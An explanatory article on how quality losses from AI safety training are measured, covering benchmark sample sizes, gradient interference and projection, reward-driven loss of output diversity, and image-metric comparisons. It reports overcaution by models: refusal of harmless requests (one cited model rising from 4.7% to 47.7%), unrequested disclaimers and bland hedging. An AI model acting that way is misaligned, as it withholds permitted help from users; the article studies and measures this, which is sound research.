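# How Quality Losses Caused by AI Safety Training Are Detected

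## What is a quiet quality loss, and who is placed to see it?

A quiet quality loss, or diffuse loss, is a small decline in an AI model's ordinary answers, spread over so many of them that no single answer proves it. Training a chatbot or image generator to avoid harmful outputs can also make it slightly worse at unrelated tasks. A chatbot might give a vaguer recipe, leave a date out of a summary, or offer ten story ideas that are all versions of the same story. Models without the loss make these mistakes too, but less often, so finding the loss requires comparing many outputs from before the training with many from after it.

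Safety training is also only one possible cause of a quality loss. Several of the best-documented declines in released models had other causes, but they still help show which detection methods work.

### From base model to safety fine-tune

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer has trained only to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. Image generators go through a similar stage with pictures. For language models, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model continues the text it is given instead of answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). A question about tax deadlines may produce four more questions about tax deadlines, because web pages often list questions together.

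Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to prompts. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers and a record of which one people liked better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. The reward may come from a program that checks a sum, or from a second model trained to predict human preferences. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

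The safety fine-tune is the part of post-training that aims to reduce harmful outputs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual data as prompts on sensitive topics, each paired with a refusal for the model to imitate. Some developers run this as a separate step. Others mix safety examples into the general training data, so they have no checkpoint from just before the safety fine-tune and must train a second model without those examples to get an equivalent.

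### The alignment tax

The standard measure of the damage is the alignment tax, which some researchers call the safety tax:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model averages 72 on a set of general maths, coding and reading tests before safety training and 70.5 on the same tests afterwards, its alignment tax is 1.5 points.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax this way, but its formula treats the pre-trained model as "before", while its experiments start from models that already follow instructions. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) applies the term to preference training in general, following a 2022 finding that such training had lowered a model's scores on some public language tests. To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer needs the last checkpoint without it. A comparison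 that starts from the base model also includes every gain and loss from learning to follow instructions, and the gains can easily hide a loss caused by safety training.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer definition of the tax. It uses only benign prompts (requests that raise no safety concern), in this case reasoning tasks, and counts the tax as zero whenever the score holds steady or rises. Because test scores vary by chance, and this definition counts chance drops in full but chance gains as zero, a model that has lost nothing will show a small tax on average. The paper also presents a training method that kept general reasoning scores intact, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" reduce general performance.

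The alignment tax also depends on the tests used to measure it. A maths benchmark doesn't measure vivid writing or fresh ideas, so a model can have an alignment tax of zero and still have become duller to use.

### Four kinds of loss

Blandness is generic, hedged or moralizing output where a more specific answer was possible. For example, someone asks which of two named laptops is better for editing video, and gets three paragraphs that explain how people's needs differ and advise comparing the specifications. Everything in the answer is true, but it doesn't help much.

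An artifact is an unwanted feature that recurs across a model's outputs, so a single odd output doesn't count. For example, an image generator might start to draw teacups with two handles in one picture out of fifty, or a chatbot might open every other email with the same cheerful phrase.

Reduced output diversity means that a model's answers differ less from one another. A café owner might ask a model for a name on twenty different days and get "The Daily Grind" on eleven of them. Any one of those answers is fine, so the loss can't be seen in a single reply. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, start from the observation that post-trained models vary less than their base models. Safety training may not be the cause, however. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness probably begins in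 the base model and that later training only brings it out.

The remaining kind is failure to follow the details of a prompt. For example, a user asks for a 100-word notice that mentions both the Tuesday and the Thursday session, and gets 160 words that leave out Thursday. A careful reader can catch this fault in one answer, although one fault is not evidence of a decline. Other cases are harder to catch. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) documents models that change a claim in a text they are summarizing without saying so, which only a reader who has the original would notice.

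Over-refusal, which means declining a benign prompt as if it were harmful, is different because the user sees it at once. A person who asks how to shoot a portrait at night and reads "I can't help with that" doesn't need a second answer to compare it with. Zahraei and colleagues list the ways a model can mishandle a text and mark refusal as "fully detectable". Researchers can measure it without an earlier version of the model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, takes safe prompts that merely sound sensitive, labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and reports the share of refusals.

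The line between a quiet quality loss and blandness is unclear, and grading schemes draw it in different places. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores answers to benign prompts from 0 to 10. A useful answer with a brief disclaimer gets a 2, and a refusal with a generic pointer gets an 8. The grader separately checks for unrequested warnings, moralizing and watered-down content. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale, with hedging and missing details on the second step. Both scales look for signs of excess caution, so either could miss the laptop answer, which contains no warning or apology.

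### What each observer can compare

The developer has the checkpoints from before and after safety training, or can make them. It can run the same prompts on both, hire people to compare the results, and send different versions to different users. It also knows what it changed and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers often keep collecting user feedback and updating a system after release. They can therefore check a suspicion from one source against evidence from another.

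A business customer reaches the model through a programming interface (API) and builds its own product on top. It may have access to a pinned version, which is a named version that the provider promises to keep unchanged. While the provider serves both the old version and the new one, the customer can run its own prompts on each. But the two releases usually differ in much more than safety training, and the customer never gets the checkpoint from just before the safety fine-tune. The customer also isn't always testing a model alone. A product such as ChatGPT combines several models with filters, web access and other software, and a change in any of these other parts can alter the answers even when the models stay the same.

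An ordinary user has only memory and a few conversations to judge by. Someone who felt in March that the chatbot wrote better in January usually can't check, because the old version is gone. They may not know when it was replaced, and the questions they ask have also changed.

Outside evaluators can test only what the developer releases. For a closed model, that is the same interface customers use. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that developers often release the base model too. Comparing the base model with the final one shows the combined effect of all post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training. A few projects release more versions. The makers of Olmo 3 publish checkpoints from every post-training stage, which let Karouzos and colleagues follow a loss of diversity from stage to stage. Zahraei and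 colleagues tested a version of another open model, Tulu 3, that had gone through supervised fine-tuning without the safety data. Outsiders have no comparable access to the most widely used closed models.

Evidence of a loss can reach these observers through four detection channels:

- Automated metrics are scores that a program, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' outputs), computes over a fixed set of prompts.
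- In a human preference study, people compare two models' outputs side by side, and the result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer a given model.
- An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do, using data such as how often they rephrase a request or stop using it.
- Complaints are what users report of their own accord, to the company or in public.

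### How many answers it takes

Automated metrics, preference studies and A/B tests are all subject to sampling error, because each uses only a sample of the prompts that people might send, and a different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger unseen pool, which makes it possible to calculate the size of the error. For questions that a model gets either right or wrong, the variance of a single result is p × (1 − p), where p is the true share of right answers. The typical error of the average, called the standard error, is √(p × (1 − p) / n), where n is the number of questions.

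If a model's true score is 80%, its measured score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it will land between 77.5% and 82.5% roughly 95% of the time. A one-point decline is easy to miss within that range. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026) points out that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two different models.

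Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. A test with low power misses most real declines. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that statistically significant differences found in small samples also tend to exaggerate the true difference, because only a chance overestimate is large enough to reach significance.

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, which means missing one real difference in five. Each choice corresponds to a number of standard errors, 1.96 for the false alarms and 0.84 for the power. Their sum is 2.80, and its square is about 7.85. This gives the rule:

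number of questions = 7.85 × variance ÷ (difference)²

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark falls from 80% to 79%, and the developer has tested the old checkpoint so heavily that its 80% is certain. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the squared difference is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The new checkpoint has to answer 7.85 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0001 = 12,560 questions. MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, has 12,032 questions (Kotawala, 2026, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*), so even it is slightly too small to detect a one-point loss to the usual standard.

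In most comparisons, the old score is also uncertain. When the two scores come from separate groups of prompts or users, both have sampling error and the variances add, so each group needs twice as many observations. In the example, that means about 25,000 in each group, or 50,000 in total. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a loss half as large takes four times the data. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions comes from an example with a three-point gap, which is much easier to detect.

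Developers need fewer questions if they put the same ones to both checkpoints. Some questions are hard for every model, and comparing results question by question removes that part of the noise. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that this method cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, which would bring the 25,000 down to about 11,700. A checkpoint and its safety-tuned successor probably agree on more questions than two unrelated models do, so the reduction should be larger for them.

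Related questions, by contrast, make a benchmark less precise. Many questions about the same passage of text amount to fewer independent observations than there are questions. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Making up for that takes about nine times as many questions. Kotawala compared neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro and found that four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect at 80% power. Adjusting for questions from the same subject raised that to six.

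All these figures are for an average over many kinds of prompt, but a safety fine-tune may reduce quality more on some kinds than on others. A one-point average loss could come entirely from a ten-point loss on medication questions, if they make up a tenth of the benchmark. Because the number of questions needed falls with the square of the loss, a test on medication questions alone would need about a hundredth as many, or some 130 under the same assumptions. A pharmacy with a pinned version could run that test in an afternoon if it thought to check medication questions separately.

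## How can safety training change answers it was not aimed at?

Every answer from a language model depends on the same billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights that produce a refusal also help to produce recipes and summaries, so adjusting them to make refusals more likely can change the recipes and summaries too. Safety training that uses a reward can also make a model give the same few answers repeatedly, even on prompts where any answer would be safe.

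### Interference between shared weights

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the model's outputs are far from the ones the developer wants. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step shifts all the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient.

A plain safety fine-tune follows only the gradient of the safety loss. Its effect on everything else depends on the gradient of a general loss, measured on ordinary tasks such as maths problems or summaries. For a small step:

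change in general loss ≈ −(step size) × (safety gradient · general gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, the safety step also improves general performance, and if it is negative, the general loss rises.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a safety gradient of (1, −0.5), a general gradient of (0.2, 1) and a step size of 0.1. The dot product is 1 × 0.2 + (−0.5) × 1 = −0.3, so the general loss changes by −0.1 × (−0.3) = +0.03. The safety loss falls by about 0.1 × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.125. The general loss rises because the safety step increases the second weight by 0.05, and the general loss is very sensitive to increases in that weight.

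This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight slope and ignores curvature. It describes only one training step, while a real run has hundreds or thousands, some of which may undo the damage of others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on continual learning builds on this estimate, list interference as one source of the alignment tax, along with the choice of data, poorly calibrated refusals and the settings of the training software. Image generators can also lose quality when their internal representations of prompts contract.

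### Removing the conflict

A developer who can measure both gradients can take the conflict out of the step before applying it. The method is called projection:

corrected gradient = safety gradient − (safety · general ÷ general · general) × general gradient

In the example, the general gradient's dot product with itself is 0.2² + 1² = 1.04, and −0.3 ÷ 1.04 is about −0.288. The corrected gradient is (1, −0.5) + 0.288 × (0.2, 1), which is about (1.058, −0.212). Its dot product with the general gradient is zero, so the 0.03 rise in general loss disappears. The safety loss still falls by about 0.116, which is 93% of the original decrease.

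Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate the general gradients from one or two hundred examples each of helpful and truthful answers, and re-estimate them every few steps because they change as the weights change. Their method removes all of the safety gradient's overlap with those gradients, including overlap that would have helped. The *SAVeR²* paper corrects the safety gradient only when its dot product with the general gradient is negative.

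To test their version, Sun, Zhang and colleagues took two small models that already followed instructions and trained them on 10,000 safety examples, with and without projection. The runs without projection added only safety data, so they isolate its effect. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The most intensive recipe, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9 without projection and to 64.0 with it. The share of correct answers on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell from 3.3% to 0.5% without projection and to 3.0% with it.

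On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, however, projection made the same model's loss larger. Its score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 after plain safety training and to 70.6 with projection. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 67.3 to 43.3 on IFEval after plain safety training, and projection brought it back only to 57.7. Projection also lowered Llama's safety score on one test of unsafe requests, from 59.4 to 45.8.

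Projection protects different qualities depending on the reference examples. When the researchers used only helpfulness examples in a preference-optimization run, the SimpleQA score recovered only slightly, from 1.6% to 1.9%. With only truthfulness examples, it reached 3.2%, but the IFEval score dropped by a point and a half. The researchers chose neither set to protect vivid prose or variety.

### How a reward narrows the range of answers

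Interference can occur in any kind of training. Reinforcement learning adds a separate pressure, which appears even in an idealized model with no shared weights.

Developers usually reward the model for good answers and penalize it for moving too far from a reference model, typically the checkpoint from before this stage. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, q(y) the probability under the new model, R(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The training goal is to make this as large as possible:

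Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) ÷ p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ q(y) − 1) to the goal. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

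R(y) − β(log(q(y) ÷ p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log q(y) = log p(y) + R(y) ÷ β + a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory from 2007 and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, relies on the same formula.

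The exponential concentrates the probability on answers with higher reward. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels, and their relative odds change by a factor of exp((R(a) − R(b)) ÷ β). When β is small, a slightly higher reward greatly raises one answer's odds relative to the other.

Suppose the reference model has ten openings for a bedtime story and uses each 10% of the time. Nine earn a reward of 0.8 and one earns 1.0. With β = 0.1, the favoured opening becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as each of the others, and its share rises to 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 9), or 45%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the share is 86%, so the other nine openings together appear in only one story out of seven, even though they were almost as good.

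The same arithmetic applies to blandness. A reward model might learn from safety comparisons to give 0.2 extra to any answer with a disclaimer, whether or not the prompt calls for one. If 5% of the reference model's answers to a benign prompt had a disclaimer, the share would rise to 28% in the optimal policy at β = 0.1, though no single disclaimer would look odd.

The penalty limits how far answers can collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer with a nonzero probability in the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That is right in the strict sense that no answer disappears, but the remaining probability can be very small. At β = 0.05, each of the nine neglected story openings keeps a share of 1.6%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*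 (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts, so a developer has to tune the penalty carefully.

The formula applies to any reward, not only rewards for safety. When answers to a prompt earn different rewards, it concentrates probability on the higher-scoring ones, and when rewards tie, it leaves the reference probabilities unchanged. Human raters' preference for familiar text can create such differences even on harmless prompts. So if a model loses variety during a reward stage that includes safety data, the safety data may not be the cause. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs stop before reaching.

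### What happens when researchers add only safety data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, ran one of the clearest experiments on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They trained each finished model further, with five passes over 1,000 safety examples and no other data. They used two sets of examples. DirectRefusal paired harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain had long reasoning that varied from question to question.

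The main model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% on three tests of maths and science before safety training. Its average fell to 56.3% after safety training with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal, which is below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. The share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal.

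They repeated the experiment on two more models, using only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to measure reasoning:

| Model | GPQA accuracy: before / SafeChain / DirectRefusal | Harmful answers: before / SafeChain / DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 51.5 / 35.4 | 60.4 / 30.8 / 0.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 54.5 / 40.4 | 50.7 / 42.1 / 6.3 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 41.4 / 34.8 | 29.5 / 30.5 / 1.2 |

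The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be due to chance. The SafeChain losses are less certain, because these GPQA scores correspond to a set of 198 questions, on which a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. DeepSeek32B's one-point loss amounts to two questions. The seven-point loss for s1.1-32B would be weak evidence by itself, but its scores also fell on both maths tests.

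Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by eight points but didn't reduce its rate of harmful answers. If that loss is real, it can't be a result of the model becoming safer. It may instead come from fine-tuning on a thousand examples that look unlike the model's usual output. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar for DeepSeek32B: SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model, so it probably resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote and disrupted it less.

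The short, fixed reasoning in DirectRefusal may have caused the larger losses by teaching the model to stop thinking early. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, so length alone may not explain them. Huang and colleagues didn't run a control with 1,000 harmless examples in the same format, so their experiment shows the effect of adding a safety dataset, but not how much of that effect comes from its safety content.

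These losses are also larger than a developer would normally accept in a released model. A model that has lost half its reasoning accuracy can be identified without a subtle test. Huang and colleagues used a deliberately simple training recipe, with the safety stage last and no general data mixed in.

The *SAVeR²* paper tests a more careful recipe, which mixes reasoning problems with the safety prompts in every training step and applies the conflict-only projection described above. The paper says this effectively eliminates the safety tax, and most of the averages support the claim. Across five general tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rose from 45.9 to 47.4 and the 14-billion model's from 73.4 to 73.8, while the 7-billion model's fell from 65.5 to 64.8.

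That last average hides a drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.8 to 33.7. The scores are consistent with 166 problems, so the model solved about ten fewer. A drop of this size could be due to chance, and only a problem-by-problem comparison would help to settle whether it was. When the researchers switched projection off, the score was 32.5, about two problems lower, so projection did little to prevent the drop.

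The recipe includes reasoning problems, so practice on maths may have hidden a loss that the safety data caused in the finished model. A version trained without the reasoning problems shows the effect of the safety data more closely. It scored 30.1 on the programming test and 90.6 on a maths test where the original model scored 92.8.

### Creative writing and villains

The experiments above measured facts, maths, code and instruction following. Evidence on writing is weaker, because most of it compares models that differ in much more than safety data. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) studies how post-training reduces the variety of themes, emotion and style in fiction. It notes that research on alignment's side effects rarely looks at creative work, and that the studies that do usually compare a base model with one finished model. Even comparing models after each stage of post-training doesn't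 isolate the effect of the safety examples within a stage.

Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach by removing a habit. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to repeat the opinion that a user seems to hold. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, collected 400 of its replies, and trained it to make those replies less likely in ordinary conversation. They gave little weight to the first 15 or so tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply, because otherwise the model could have met the training goal only by dropping openers such as "You are absolutely right!"

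A separate model trained on human preferences then compared stories written before and after the change. It rated the new version higher in 88% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B and 70% for Qwen2.5 7B. On another creative-writing test the gains were much smaller, from 40.2 to 42.0 and from 31.1 to 34.2, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Still, the results suggest that a trained habit can keep a model from producing writing it is otherwise capable of. The habit here is sycophancy, though, and the main experiment did not test whether safety data has the same effect.

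The work that most directly blames safety training for worse fiction is *Too Good to be Bad* by Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025). They asked 18 model versions, all well-known systems at the time, to play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model marked every inconsistency with the character's description, and a formula turned the marks into a score:

score = 5 − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction + 0.15 × number of dialogue turns

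Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the encounter as a shouting match, with insults and shoving instead of manipulation. The model didn't refuse, so a reader without the character notes might have found the scene only a bit crude.

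Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they tested only finished models and didn't compare any of them with a version trained without safety data, so their experiment doesn't show this. Villains might also be harder to play for other reasons. They made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, so models may have seen fewer of them, and playing a plausible liar requires saying one thing while meaning another. The judge was also a language model and may have had its own difficulty with villains.

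Some of the results fit the safety explanation poorly. Among the villains, the trait "loyal" drew a higher average penalty (3.74) than "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33). The paper cites the low ranks of the Claude models, which it describes as strongly aligned, as support for the explanation, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored even lower. Safety training remains a reasonable hypothesis. Researchers could test it by running the same 800 characters on two versions of an open model, one trained with the safety data and one without. Tulu 3 already has both versions at the supervised fine-tuning stage.

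### Is the tax unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for the pipeline they tested, in which safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss safety training more generally in a short passage on the alignment tax in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of 373 studies. They argue that the existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommend measuring safety and usefulness together in each case instead of making "an assumption of unavoidable utility loss". Safety training may still have made a particular model less useful.

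Several newer methods reportedly cause little or no loss of quality. *SafeSteer* (2026) trains a student model to learn safe behaviour from a teacher model whose internal activity has been pushed towards refusal. The researchers compared the student with the original model on 300 general prompts by plotting each model's internal state at the end of each prompt as a point in two dimensions. The two sets of points overlapped almost entirely, and the paper concludes that the method avoids this loss, known as the alignment tax. The overlap is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the detail in a state with thousands of dimensions, and the comparison was made before either model had begun its answer.

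Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added safety data much earlier, while training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that behave well. On questions about high-stakes situations, the base model's rate of choosing the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. All the models then went through identical post-training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added documents, although at a different stage from a normal safety fine-tune.

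The paper calls the loss in quality a "minimal safety tax". The average score over seven general tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout the training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score of the model with documents throughout fell from 66% to 55%. Calling these losses minimal is partly a matter of judgment. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each version was trained only once and identical runs can differ by chance.

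Much of the disagreement arises because studies count different answers. Writing a correct proof does not conflict with refusing to help build a weapon, so a loss of mathematical skill is a by-product of shared weights and the choice of training data, and better methods may well remove it. A convincing fictional liar, or a frank answer about a drug overdose, is closer to what safety training tries to suppress. To keep such answers good, the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

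In *SAVeR²*, safety training left a 7-billion-parameter model's general average within a point of the original, but the model's rate of refusing harmless requests on three over-refusal tests rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. The researchers then trained another version with benign prompts added to prevent this, and it still refused 22.3% of the harmless requests.

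## Why can automated scores stay flat while outputs get worse?

An automated score measures only the features in its formula. If safety training damages something else, the score stays flat. Running more prompts doesn't help, because a larger sample only reduces chance error. The clearest evidence comes from image generators, where different metrics have given conflicting results for the same safety-trained models.

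### What FID measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs. Inception, an image-classification network, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers called features. FID then compares the two sets' feature averages and how the features vary, and lower scores are better. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID for an earlier kind of image generator.

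For a single feature, the formula reduces to:

FID = (real mean − generated mean)² + (real standard deviation − generated standard deviation)²

If a feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the photographs, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the generated images, the distance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. For all the features together, it is:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

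Here μr and μg are the lists of real and generated means, Σr and Σg are tables of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table.

The FID formula doesn't include the prompts. Suppose half the prompts are for a red apple beside a green pear, the other half are for a green apple beside a red pear, and the generator swaps the colours every time. Every picture is wrong, but the set has the same mix of pictures as a correct one, so its FID is the same.

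FID can also improve when the pictures don't. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID substantially just by matching the mix of object classes that Inception assigned to the generated images to that of the real ones.

FID can also get worse while individual pictures improve. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) varied the number of steps that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, takes to turn random noise into a picture. More steps raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, which rates each image separately, but made FID worse. About two thirds of the rise in FID came from a single combination of features, which Lee and Kim link to simple composition. The extra steps produced more pictures of a single, uncluttered subject, while the reference photographs, from the COCO collection,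 are often cluttered. The experiment involved no safety training, but it means that a developer can't accept a safety fine-tune just because FID held steady or improved, since the individual pictures may still have become worse.

*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that the link between image quality and FID also depends on which photographs are in the reference set, even with a different feature network or distance formula.

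### What CLIPScore and TIFA measure

CLIPScore takes the prompt into account. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to turn a picture and its prompt into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. The score is based on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cosine = (image embedding · text embedding) ÷ (length of image embedding × length of text embedding)

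*CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and averages the result over all pairs. Papers on image safety appear to multiply the cosine by 100 instead, so 0.265 becomes a score of 26.5.

CLIP is much better at detecting which things a sentence mentions than how they relate. In an example from *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP has trouble distinguishing an orange square and a blue triangle from an orange triangle and a blue square. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man" get almost the same CLIPScore for the same picture. The generator that swapped the colours of the apples and pears might therefore get only a slightly lower CLIPScore.

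TIFA checks the details of a prompt one at a time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had a language model split each prompt into elements and write questions about them. For "A photo of three dogs", the questions include "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second language model filters out faulty questions, and a vision model then answers the rest by examining the generated picture:

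TIFA = questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked

The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. To test the metric, Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how well 800 images matched their prompts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore, where 1 means identical rankings.

TIFA also gets some answers wrong; the best vision model in the original study agreed with people on 84.5% of the questions. Raters were told to judge how well each image matched its prompt, not the image's quality, so TIFA's correlation with their ratings doesn't show that it measures quality. Since every question comes from the prompt, a picture of "a teacup on a table" can get full marks even if the cup has two handles. The standard procedure also generates only one image per prompt, so it can't measure output diversity.

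### Eight safety methods, re-tested

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA to check whether safety methods for image generators preserve quality as well as their papers had suggested. They listed how 12 earlier methods had been evaluated. Ten of the papers reported both FID and CLIPScore, the other two reported only one of these scores, and just one of the 12 included a human study.

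The researchers describe the two scores as convenient and widely adopted, but they don't examine why each team chose them. Another plausible reason is that a new method is easier to compare with older ones when all are measured with the same scores. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) also presents a safety benchmark that measures prompt adherence with CLIPScore and image quality with FID.

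Yousaf and colleagues re-tested eight safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, most of them designed to prevent sexual images. Four (DES, AdvUnlearn, SafeCLIP and SafeR-CLIP) retrain the text encoder, which turns a prompt into embeddings. STEREO, RECE and MACE edit the network that generates the image, and SLD steers that network during generation. Each comparison adds only the safety method to the same starting model, which isolates that method's effect. SAGE, in the last row, is the researchers' own repair of DES.

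| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | Unsafe prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 35.1% |
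| SafeCLIP | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 38.1% |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

The main example is DES, which blocked nearly all the unsafe prompts, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23, and lowered CLIPScore only from 26.5 to 25.5. FID and CLIPScore suggest almost no loss of quality, but TIFA fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative drop of 6.2%. The standard error of the 4.7-point drop is only about one point, even when all the questions about a picture count as one observation, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

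The loss was largest for food, where the TIFA score fell from 84.1 to 71.1. The paper reports this as a 13.0% drop, but it is 13.0 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. The benchmark has 911 food questions, so the safety-trained model got roughly 118 more of them wrong. Accuracy on spatial relations fell by only about one point.

Other tests also found losses. On GenEval, which checks for objects, colours and counts, DES scored 6.8% below the original model and MACE 40.5% below. On 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, a language model judge gave DES 44.5 and the original model 56.1. That is a relative loss of about 21%, although the sample is small.

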